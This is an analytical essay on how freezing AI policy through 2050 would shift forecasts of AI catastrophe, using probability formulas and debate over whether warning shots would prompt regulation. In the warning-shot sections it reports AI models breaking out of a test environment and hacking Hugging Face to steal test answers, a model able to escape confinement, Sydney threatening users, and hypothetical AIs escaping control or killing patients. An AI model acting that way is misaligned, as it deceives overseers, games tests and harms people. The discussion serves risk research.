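# Freezing AI Policy Through 2050: Its Effect on Forecasts of Catastrophe and the Role of Regulation After a Warning Shot

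## What a policy freeze means and why forecasters disagree about it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often express them as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. In September 2026, a group of leading AI models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Anyone who makes such a forecast assumes something about what governments will do in the meantime, usually without stating it. How should the 6% change if AI policy stayed the same until 2050?

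Under a policy freeze, laws, rules and treaties on AI stay as they are now until the end of 2050. Some people think a freeze would make catastrophe considerably more likely, because it rules out later safeguards, especially the rules that a serious AI incident would prompt. Others would leave their estimate of the probability roughly unchanged, because they expect governments to do little in any case. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding how much effort AI policy deserves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, observes that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts rarely show them what difference their own decisions would make. It recommends asking how the numbers would change under different choices, and a freeze is one such choice.

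### The policy forecast inside a risk forecast

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) uses an election to explain the difference between unconditional, conditional and causal forecasts. Suppose someone in 2025 wants to know the chance of a bad US economy in 2027. An unconditional forecast averages over every way the future may go, including both a Democratic and a Republican win in the 2026 elections, so the forecaster also has to estimate who will win. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some stated event happens, such as the probability of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. That probability may be high even if a Democratic win does the economy no harm, because a slump already under way in 2026 would help the Democrats win and could last into 2027. Finding the effect of the win itself requires a causal forecast, which is the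 probability of what would follow if somebody made the event happen and left everything else unchanged.

The same points apply to AI policy. A person who forecasts a 6% chance of catastrophe has averaged the risk across futures in which governments license AI developers, repeal existing rules, or do little, weighting each future by its likelihood. Two people can therefore both say 6% for different reasons. One may think AI is very dangerous but expect strong rules to arrive in time, while the other thinks it is fairly safe and expects no rules. If both were asked to assume a policy freeze, the first would give a higher forecast than the second, because they could no longer count on new rules to reduce the risk.

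The gap between conditional and causal forecasts also matters here, perhaps more than in the election case. If AI policy stayed frozen for 24 years, a likely reason would be that AI progress had stalled or that nothing alarming had happened. Risk would then be low, but not because of the freeze. (Other reasons would suggest higher risk, such as an industry strong enough to block every bill.) The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction for climate change between efforts to cut emissions, which lowered the risk, and evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than people had feared, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. People who argue about a policy freeze mostly have the causal question in mind. They want to know how much freezing policy would change the risk in the world as it is.

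Causal questions are hard to pose well. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) grants that they are more relevant to decisions, but warns that the answers will depend heavily on the details of the regulation being considered. Even for an ordinary conditional forecast, Abaluck lists five things a forecaster must specify: the condition, the outcome and how severe it must be, the deadline, the population it covers, and the part AI plays in causing it. For a policy freeze, the condition is the hardest of these to specify. The other four are fairly easy: the outcome is an AI catastrophe, the deadline is the end of 2050, the population is everyone on Earth, and AI has to be the cause.

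### What a freeze fixes and what it leaves free

Official bodies already publish projections that assume the law will not change. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides budget figures to the US Congress, builds its baseline on the assumption that current tax and spending laws generally remain in place. For its 2026 projections, CBO counted laws in force as of January 14 of that year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a closer parallel to a policy freeze. Its Current Policies Scenario, described in *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), counts only measures already in legislation or regulation, while its Stated Policies Scenario also includes what governments have signalled they intend to do. Leaving out those intentions is a strong assumption. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, pointed out that the Current Policies Scenario assumes governments abandon their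 plans.

A policy freeze on AI resembles the Current Policies Scenario. It includes only laws passed by December 2026, even if some of their articles start to apply later. Laws with an expiry date still expire on schedule. Bills, strategy papers and summit promises do not count.

A policy freeze differs from "business as usual." The IEA notes that in parts of the energy system, business as usual would mean that the present process of change continues or even speeds up. On that reading, a government that has been writing AI rules every year would write more of them. Surveys of AI risk sometimes use the phrase for a scenario in which organisations and governments keep their present practices and add no new safeguards. That scenario is stricter than a policy freeze because it also assumes that companies don't change their practices.

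| Kind of change | During a policy freeze |
|---|---|
| New statutes, and repeal or weakening of old ones | Stops |
| New regulations under existing statutes | Stops |
| New or amended treaties | Stops |
| New subsidies or legal exemptions that speed up AI | Stops |
| Routine enforcement of present rules | Goes on |
| New emergency orders under powers already in law | Depends on the reading |
| Court rulings on existing law | Goes on |
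| Company practice, including voluntary safeguards | Goes on |
| Technical progress, in AI and in methods of making it safe | Goes on |

Emergency orders are the hardest part of the freeze to interpret. Many statutes give officials powers that they have seldom or never used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* mentions two possible examples. One is Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which some forecasters saw as the earliest plausible route to a government restricting a model's release. The other is an export-control directive of June 12, 2026, with which the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic. On a loose reading of the freeze, lawmakers can do nothing new but officials may still use any power they held in December 2026, so a government could respond to an incident within days. On a strict reading, officials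 must also keep to their existing pattern of using those powers, so an order like the one in June could not follow a future incident. A forecaster who expects an agency with broad existing powers to respond first to a disaster will give quite different answers under the two readings.

A freeze also stops governments from making matters worse. They could not repeal existing safeguards, spend new public money on faster AI development, or pass laws that shield developers from liability. Some of the bad policies it prevents might be responses to an incident. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a halt to frontier AI development, imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and that AI companies then argue for rushing ahead to build better defences against pandemics. If governments accepted that argument and funded the rush, the incident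 would have raised the risk, and a freeze would have prevented that increase.

The things a policy freeze leaves free to change could matter a great deal over 24 years. Companies might tighten their own safeguards after a frightening incident, even if no law required it. Judges could hold a developer liable for a disaster under ordinary negligence law, and fear of further judgments might then lead developers to take some of the precautions a statute would require. Safety research could succeed, or AI could become far more capable than the people who wrote the 2026 rules had in mind, so that the same rules would protect less each year.

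### Catastrophes, major harm events and warning shots

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the people alive, or about 830 million of today's 8.3 billion. Other writers use a much lower threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for example, includes loss of life, injury or property damage on the scale of a major natural disaster. An event could meet that definition while killing thousands of times fewer people than the 10% threshold requires.

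For smaller events, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a "major harm event" as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. It uses this threshold in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate forecasts in past tournaments).

A warning shot is a serious, widely noticed AI incident that shows a larger danger but is far smaller than a catastrophe. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that people have since used it both broadly and narrowly. An AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but fails before doing any harm counts as a warning shot in the broad sense, while the narrow sense requires mass death or something comparable.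 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records an even narrower definition, under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about later ones. That definition comes from writers concerned mainly with human extinction, who could still count an event that killed a tenth of humanity as a warning. If the outcome to avoid is itself the death of a tenth of humanity, a warning shot has to be much smaller.

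A major harm event is not necessarily a warning shot, and vice versa. A software fault that slowly costs power companies $100 billion might not alarm anyone about AI in general. An AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory and is shut down within the hour might change the minds of policymakers around the world, even if it kills no one.

The 10% threshold for a catastrophe is more than 16 million times the 50 deaths that make a major harm event. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 million and 35 million. An AI-made pandemic as deadly as that would reach only 2% to 4% of the threshold. In principle, a long series of incidents could horrify the public while the catastrophe could still be prevented.

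Reactive regulation means binding rules that governments adopt because of an incident. It excludes voluntary pledges and summit declarations, as well as rules that passed after an incident but were coming anyway. It is hard to check whether an incident caused a rule, since a disaster often prompts legislators to finally pass a bill drafted years earlier.

### The two views

On the first view, a freeze blocks most of the protection that future policy would otherwise bring. Governments often act only after something has gone wrong, and *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight may become politically thinkable only after a concrete incident changes which worries seem reasonable. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a decent chance that much stronger action will one day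 be warranted but wants firmer evidence of imminent danger first. The rules of December 2026 don't reflect this conditional support, which may be valuable, and a freeze would keep it from becoming policy. Some of the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed reasoned this way, expecting warning events to bring protective mandates before any event could kill 10% of humanity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a game-theoretic argument that also fits this view. In its model of rivals racing to build advanced AI, fear of disaster affects leader and follower equally, so a warning shot alone does not slow the race. It helps only if it leads regulators to change the rivals' incentives, for example by making developers liable for harm. If that is right, a warning shot during a freeze would bring very little benefit.

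People who hold the second view expect so little policy change, in either direction, that a freeze would make almost no difference. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a low perceived likelihood that the US federal government will adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk in the next five to ten years. An incident might not change this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will ever come, and think that humanity might respond to one minimally or in a way that backfires. Their position shows that the second view does not require optimism about AI. Someone who thinks the danger is very high but expects no adequate response has already assumed something close to a freeze in their forecast, as has someone who thinks the danger is tiny and sees no reason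 for governments to act.

The first view is right only if several conditions all hold. A warning shot, or some other spur to action, must come before the catastrophe and leave enough time to respond. Governments must then be fairly likely to adopt binding rules, and those rules must reach the developers who pose the danger, including those in other countries. The rules must also provide protection that companies, courts and existing emergency powers would not have supplied. Finally, the protection lost to the freeze must outweigh the benefit of preventing deregulation and subsidies.

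The second view can be right if any one of these conditions fails badly. New rules might hardly ever pass, have little effect, or come too late, or good and bad changes might roughly cancel out. But the view has to hold through 2050. The five to ten years that Romanosky and colleagues consider end by 2036 at the latest, which leaves at least fourteen more in which a government could act. Their finding also concerns only comprehensive federal measures in one country. A freeze could do serious harm by blocking even a single narrow rule, if that rule applied to the most dangerous systems.

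## The arithmetic: when a freeze changes the forecast and when it does not

The two views of a freeze draw on the same few quantities, and a little algebra shows which of them people must disagree about to reach different numbers. Let C stand for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 and F for a policy freeze. P(C) is the unconditional forecast, and P(C|F), the probability of C given F, is the forecast conditional on a freeze. Policy either stays frozen or it does not, so by the law of total probability

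P(C) = P(F) × P(C|F) + P(not F) × P(C|not F)

Subtracting both sides from P(C|F), and writing P(not F) for 1 − P(F), gives the amount by which the forecast should move for someone who learns that policy will stay frozen:

P(C|F) − P(C) = P(not F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|not F)]

This gap is a product, so it is small whenever either factor is small. The first factor, P(not F), is the chance that policy changes. If someone is 90% sure of a freeze and has an unconditional forecast of 6%, their forecast given a freeze can be at most 6.7%, because frozen futures alone would otherwise contribute more than 6%. The second factor is the difference in risk between frozen futures and the rest. It is small if policy has little effect on AI risk, or if good and bad policies cancel out.

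Taken literally, a freeze is close to impossible. Over 24 years some legislature somewhere will amend some rule on AI, so P(not F) is nearly 1 even for people who think governments will do next to nothing. Their expectation of a near-freeze affects the second factor instead. Suppose that in 85% of unfrozen futures governments make only trivial changes that leave the risk the same as under a freeze, and that in the other 15% they pass rules that halve it. The average risk without a freeze is then 92.5% of the risk with one, so a forecast of 6% rises to about 6.5% if a freeze is assumed. The argument is therefore about how likely strong rules are and how much they would reduce the risk.

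### Adding a warning shot

Let w be the chance of a warning shot by 2050. Let r1 be the chance that governments adopt strong rules if a warning shot occurs, and r0 the chance that they adopt them without one. Let e be the share of the risk that those rules remove. The overall chance of strong rules, q, is

q = w × r1 + (1 − w) × r0

Call the risk under a freeze R. If policy is free to move, the risk is still R in futures without strong rules, and it is R × (1 − e) in futures with them. Averaging the two gives an unconditional risk of R × (1 − e × q), so

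frozen risk = unconditional risk ÷ (1 − e × q)

The size of the change depends only on the product e × q, the share of the frozen risk that the forecaster expects future rules to remove. A freeze raises the forecast by about a ninth when the product is 0.1, and doubles it only when the product reaches 0.5.

The three illustrative cases below all start from the 6% that the Forecasting Research Institute obtained from AI models. They also all set w at 0.62, the median expert's probability of a major harm event by 2050 in the institute's LEAP survey. That figure is only a stand-in, since a major harm event need not be a warning shot. In the first case, r1 and r0 come from a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, where participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power for AI training if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. The remaining inputs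 are invented.

| Case | r1 | r0 | e | q | e × q | Frozen risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest response | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.112 | 6.8% |
| Strong response | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.534 | 0.427 | 10.5% |
| Weak response | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 6.1% |

Someone who believes the first or third row can reasonably say that a freeze changes little, while someone who believes the second would say it makes catastrophe about three-quarters more likely. They agree on the 6% and the chance of a warning shot, and disagree only about what governments would do and how well it would work.

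If a warning shot is certain (w = 1), the frozen risk in the modest case rises slightly, from 6.8% to 7.1%, because governments still respond only 30% of the time and their rules remove only half the risk. In the strong case it rises from 10.5% to 16.7%. Evidence that incidents are coming therefore greatly raises the estimate of frozen risk only for someone who already trusts governments to react well.

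The formula can also separate reactive regulation from the rules that governments would have passed anyway. A warning shot adds w × (r1 − r0) to the chance of strong rules. That is 0.124 out of 0.224 in the modest case, a little over half, and 0.434 out of 0.534 in the strong case, about four-fifths. Under a narrower freeze, governments could still legislate in the ordinary way, but an incident would never make them more likely to act. The risk would then be 6.4% in the modest case and 9.6% in the strong one. So in the modest case, nearly half of the harm done by a full freeze comes from blocking rules that governments would have passed without a warning shot.

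Few forecasters state the value of e × q they assume, but Ord came close in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Ord's estimates already allow for people taking the dangers more seriously over time, and Ord thought they would be substantially higher if concern and resources did not grow. The book compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before the trigger is pulled. Removing one bullet halves the risk, which corresponds to an e × q of 0.5. At that value, a freeze would raise a forecast of 6% to 12%. But Ord was counting all efforts against all existential risks, and new AI laws presumably account for only part of that.

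The formula also needs a term for harmful policies. If b is the chance that governments do something that makes AI more dangerous, and g is the proportion by which it raises the risk, the divisor becomes 1 − e × q + g × b. In the modest case, adding a 20% chance of policies that raise the risk by half lowers the frozen risk from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the effects of the good and bad policies that a freeze rules out almost cancel.

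### What the formula assumes

The formula's biggest simplification is that it treats every warning shot as early enough to act on. The 62% chance of a warning shot by 2050 includes incidents in 2049, when new rules could prevent almost nothing before the deadline, and incidents that come after the catastrophe. If only half of the warning shots left time for a response, w would effectively be 0.31, and the frozen risk would be 6.5% in the modest case and 8.0% in the strong one.

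The formula also assumes that the chance of a warning shot is independent of the underlying risk. Suppose instead that half of possible worlds are five times as dangerous as the other half, and that a warning shot has an 84% chance of occurring in the dangerous worlds and a 40% chance in the safer ones. The average chance is still 62%, but strong rules now tend to be adopted where there is most risk to remove, so the frozen risk in the strong case rises from 10.5% to 12.2%. The correlation could also run the other way, for instance if the most dangerous AI systems show no sign of trouble until it is too late. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the frozen risk to 9.2%.

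The formula also uses a single value of e, so it gives the same effect to rules that governments pass in the weeks after a disaster and rules they have worked on for years. The value of e should exclude any protection that companies, courts and existing powers would have provided anyway, or the formula will overstate the harm a freeze would do.

### Observing a freeze and imposing one

The first formula in this section holds whatever the reason for the freeze. The formula with warning shots holds only if the presence or absence of new rules is no evidence of how dangerous AI would otherwise have been. That assumption fails for anyone who looks back from 2051 and sees that policy never changed, because that would be a sign that AI progress was slow.

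A second example shows how much this can matter. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% with fast progress and 1% with slow. Suppose also that policy is much less likely to stay frozen if progress is fast, and that a freeze raises the risk by a fifth in either case. The 5% and 1% are the median expert's forecasts in the LEAP survey, and the other figures are invented.

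| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 50% | 50% |
| Risk, averaged over all policies | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that policy stays frozen | 5% | 30% |
| Risk under a freeze | 6% | 1.2% |

The unconditional risk is the average of 5% and 1%, which is 3%. Suppose that policy stays frozen. Fast worlds with a freeze make up 2.5% of all possibilities, and slow worlds with a freeze make up 15%, so the odds are six to one that progress was slow. Weighting the frozen risks by these odds gives 1/7 × 6% + 6/7 × 1.2%, or about 1.9%. A forecaster who learned of the freeze would be right to lower the estimate from 3% to 1.9%, even though the freeze made both worlds more dangerous. If someone imposed a freeze instead, the forecaster would learn nothing from it about the pace of progress. Each world would keep its 50% weight, and the risk would be 3.6%.

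Statisticians write the imposed version as P(C|do(F)). *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains the notation as the difference between the outcome we would see if a variable happened to take some value and the outcome if we set it to that value. In the example, both calculations use the same two frozen risks, 6% and 1.2%. Only the weights differ:

P(C|F) = P(fast|F) × 6% + P(slow|F) × 1.2%

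P(C|do(F)) = P(fast) × 6% + P(slow) × 1.2%

The second line is valid only if the pace of progress accounts for everything that affects both the policy and the risk. If public opinion also affects both, for example, the forecaster has to group the worlds by public opinion too.

The same reversal occurs in medicine, where it is called Simpson's paradox. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) gives an example with 850 imaginary patients in two groups. In one group, 25% of patients do well on the first treatment and 50% on the second. In the other, 80% do well on the first and 90% on the second. The second treatment is better in both groups, but when the groups are pooled, the first has the higher success rate, 56% against 54%, because doctors gave the second mostly to patients with poor prospects. If the groups existed before treatment began, giving both treatments to the same mix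 of patients would produce success rates of 44% for the first and 64% for the second. A policy freeze is like the first treatment because it mostly happens in worlds that were going to be all right anyway.

Central banks face this problem when they forecast inflation for a given path of interest rates. *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) notes that a forecast conditional on rising rates may show higher inflation (the "price puzzle") because it mixes the bank's own decisions with changes in demand and supply. Banks tend to raise rates when other forces are already pushing prices up. The paper avoids this problem by attributing the change in rates to the bank's decisions alone, rather than to its reactions to other shocks.

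Forecasts conditional on a freeze also have a problem of reverse causation, because a catastrophe would itself change policy. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a treaty to cut carbon emissions that has no effect. Voters demand it only after emissions have risen and the climate has changed in frightening ways, so emissions are higher in worlds with the treaty, and a market on the two outcomes could make it look harmful. Similarly, if AI killed a tenth of humanity in 2040, the surviving governments would almost certainly pass new laws, and policy would not have stayed the same through 2050. Read literally, "given that policy stays frozen until the end of 2050" therefore rules out nearly every future in which a catastrophe happens before the last few months, so P(C|F) is close to zero by definition.

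Selection can distort the numbers even when a policy does cause the outcome. The LessWrong post *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* describes an imaginary law that will raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with even odds. The president commissions a study and signs the law only if the study finds that the chance would be 10%. The event then has a 10% chance in worlds where the law passes, but it would have a 9% chance if the law were forced through without a study. An estimate for a policy freeze should include this selection, because a freeze removes the rules that governments would actually have passed. The right value of e is therefore the effect of those rules in the worlds where governments would have passed them. This effect may be larger than that of the same rules imposed at random if governments tend to act where action works, or smaller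 if they tend to act in a panic.

One defense of conditional forecasts probably applies less well to a freeze. *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends markets in which people bet on what will happen if a decision-maker takes some action. It argues that traders who understand the causes will take them into account, as a sensible decision-maker would. It grants that prices can mislead when the decision-maker knows more than the traders, because the decision then reveals hidden information. To fix this, it proposes setting a clear time for the decision and letting insiders trade, so that prices just before that time already include what they know. One commenter answered that the argument weakens when the bettors have little control over the decision, and that it barely works for something like an election, which combines the choices of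 millions of people. A freeze is much more like an election than like a board firing a chief executive. It would consist of bills failing in many countries over 24 years, often for reasons that also bear on the risk, with no single moment of decision.

### How to word the question

A forecaster who is asked "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe if policy does not change before 2050?" could correctly answer 1.9% or 3.6% in the example above, depending on how they interpret the "if." To get the causal answer, the person asking has to specify that something unrelated to AI imposes the freeze.

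That second part is easy to get wrong, because only an extraordinary force could maintain a freeze through fast progress and repeated incidents. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) measures a similar problem in economics by imposing the same path of oil prices on a model under different assumptions about what drives those prices. Attributing the path to an oil price shock alone, instead of to a mix of shocks, roughly doubled the scenario's departure from the model's ordinary forecast. A forecaster imagining an equally improbable freeze may invent an explanation, such as an AI industry that controls every parliament, and then raise the risk estimate because such an industry would be careless. The estimate would then include the effects of the industry's power as well as those of the freeze.

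The question must also avoid holding too much constant. Dynomight points out that anyone who controls for other variables has to include all those that influence both the action and the outcome, and none that the action influences. The pace of AI progress is hard to handle because it fits both descriptions. Fast progress makes governments more likely to act, but strict rules could also slow progress, which may be one of the main ways they would reduce risk. If the question fixes the pace of progress through 2050, it leaves out this benefit. In the worked example, "fast" and "slow" should therefore describe how quickly AI would advance without new rules. The question must also allow company behaviour to change in response to the rules.

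A suitable question might read as follows:

*Suppose that from January 1, 2027, a cause unrelated to AI prevents every government from adopting, amending or repealing any law, regulation or treaty on AI. This lasts until the end of 2050, or until an AI catastrophe if one comes sooner. Officials may still use the powers they hold today. Companies, courts, researchers and the public respond to events as they otherwise would. What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the people alive by the end of 2050?*

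This wording uses the loose reading of emergency powers. For the strict reading, the third sentence would limit officials to using those powers as they do now. The same forecaster should also give an unconditional forecast on the same day, because comparing one person's forecast under the freeze with another person's unconditional forecast mixes the effect of the freeze with their other disagreements about AI.

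Government scenario writers already use a limited version of this device. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the UK government's science office (GO-Science), leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. Other governments can still act in them. Central bankers assume some policy response in every scenario they write, and *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) argues that a scenario's meaning depends on which response that is. A policy freeze assumes no response. AI systems may still cause incidents and alarm voters, but the chance of new rules stays at zero.

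Forecasters could also replace the hypothetical with a set of conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a causal forecast is basically a combination of these. The forecaster lists the variables that might affect both the policy and the outcome, estimates the risk for every combination of them with and without the policy, and then compares cases in which only the policy differs. The worked example does this with one variable. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI model. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

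Such forecasts are hard to check because no one can run the years to 2050 both with and without a freeze. Dynomight's most reliable remedy, choosing the policy at random, is not feasible for the laws of the whole world. The institute's researchers instead use Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare causal forecasts with what happens.

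## Arguments about whether a warning shot would come and be acted on

Reactive regulation can prevent an AI catastrophe only if a warning shot comes before it, people recognise the warning, governments respond with binding rules, and those rules address the real danger in time. In the formula with warning shots, the first two conditions determine w, the third r1 and the fourth e. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is only 24%.

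### Whether a warning would come first

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that the most dangerous AI systems will give no warning, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that lets people shut it down. They conclude that any disaster people survive and learn from will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, which may do too little damage to alarm anyone. They also argue that harm from AI may stay small until it is total, just as our primate ancestors did not get a tenth of the way to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to being human.

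The opposite view is that failures grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, so some large ones should come before the largest. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. In 2022 a typical bad case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, while by 2025 families were suing over deaths. They attribute this to AI agents gaining abilities faster than they become reliable. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause failures in many places at once. Recorded incidents also rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index counts cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), though some of the rise probably reflects wider use and closer press attention.

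These trends make further incidents likely, but they are weak evidence that incidents of every intermediate size would come before a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is hundreds of millions of times the harm of a single wrongful death.

Another reason to expect early failures is that developers replace their models often. A model with goals of its own might expect its successor to have different ones, and might act before it was strong enough to succeed. But a model that expected its successors to share its goals would have good reason to wait. Uneven abilities could also lead to early failures, since a model that is excellent at hacking could misjudge how hard it is to stay hidden afterwards.

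The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that escapes human control, and their reasoning applies much less to people who use AI to build a weapon. Such people would vary in skill and patience, and some would probably fail or get caught before anyone killed a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who thinks misuse is the most likely cause of catastrophe should therefore be more confident of a warning than one who mainly fears superintelligence.

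At least one possible warning shot has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Fortune covered the incident in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), asking whether it would finally lead to AI safety regulation. If the incident counts as a warning shot, a warning has come in time for at least one kind of danger, and a freeze starting now would block any rules it has inspired that no government has yet adopted.

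### Recognising a warning

*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, by the essayist Gwern, objects that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event rather than something they can simply observe. When an AI misbehaves and no harm follows, some people see a narrow escape and others see a minor bug. Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Because the chatbot could not carry out its threats, people joked about them, and Microsoft patched the behaviour. People also disagree about whether near misses in the Cold War show that nuclear war came close or that it was never going to happen. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing terrible followed.

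Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem in *The Lemoine Effect*, named after a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, then find it hard to take seriously once the technology has improved enough to warrant it.

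A harmful incident will serve as a warning only if it surprises people, they blame AI for it, and the blame turns them against further AI development. Cyberattacks may not surprise people, because the public already expects them to get worse. A pandemic would surprise people, but they might never connect it with AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with an AI's help might carry no sign of that help. The best evidence could be in a developer's chat logs, which the developer may have deleted or may not want to disclose. Harm from military AI may not turn people against further development, because a country that sees AI win battles will probably want more of it.

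Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes one such failure in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Elmore imagines that an AI running hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. Hospitals would report the deaths separately. One would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some relatives would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that an incident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore's own warning was the release of ChatGPT, which harmed nobody but overturned Elmore's belief about how soon computers could hold a conversation.

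The LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a capable AI subverting security measures would be convincing if only an attempt to escape could explain its actions. It grants that milder incidents would look harmless and that a clear one might come too late.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the company best placed to recognize the problem was the first to miss it. After the disclosure, members of Congress and state attorneys general demanded answers, yet Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, considers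 why this incident drew attention when similar ones in the previous nine months had not. Anthropic had already reported that one of its models could escape confinement, but the report was deep in a 244-page document. The essay tentatively attributes the attention to the AI companies themselves, which stressed that the July incident mattered. If so, recognition of a warning shot depends partly on companies that have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

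Governments could rely less on publicity if the law defined which incidents officials must hear about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how well such definitions work. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for full escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no response. The exercise also exposed four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI:

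- Most triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.
- The rules assess incidents one at a time. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and each image alone might rate as a modest harm.
- Some thresholds are too vague to test, while others are so high that they miss fairly serious events.
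- The rules look for events with a clear beginning, so they overlook continuous harm, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health.

The requirement of confirmed harm is probably the most damaging of these for catastrophic risk, because it excludes near misses. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but cannot tell what that person does next, while the authorities who later find victims know nothing about the conversation. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring governments to report every case. Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some differently.

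Estimates of w and r1 both depend on how "warning shot" is defined. A broad definition, covering every incident that ought to alarm people, makes w high but r1 low, because governments will overlook many of those incidents. A narrow definition, covering only incidents that do alarm people, makes w lower and r1 higher. Combining a w from the broad definition with an r1 from the narrow one will exaggerate the harm of a freeze.

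### From alarm to rules

Pessimists about government often point to COVID-19. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that the pandemic was an easy test for governments. Few scientists do "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. Public money often pays for it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet campaigners came nowhere near a global ban, even after the pandemic killed tens of millions of people. Soares thought coordination on AI would be far harder, because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares noted that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but that countries had done little to coordinate.

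The example is weaker than it looks because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Governments may have failed to act on gain-of-function research because they did not see COVID-19 as a warning about it. Several people who replied to Soares objected instead that governments can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly even though many states had strong reasons to want them. Others cited the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking, where governments acted before any disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested that governments' uneven record might justify perhaps a 10% hope that they would behave sensibly on AI. One participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, as with ozone-damaging chemicals once industry had substitutes. By that standard,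 AI would be very hard to restrict.

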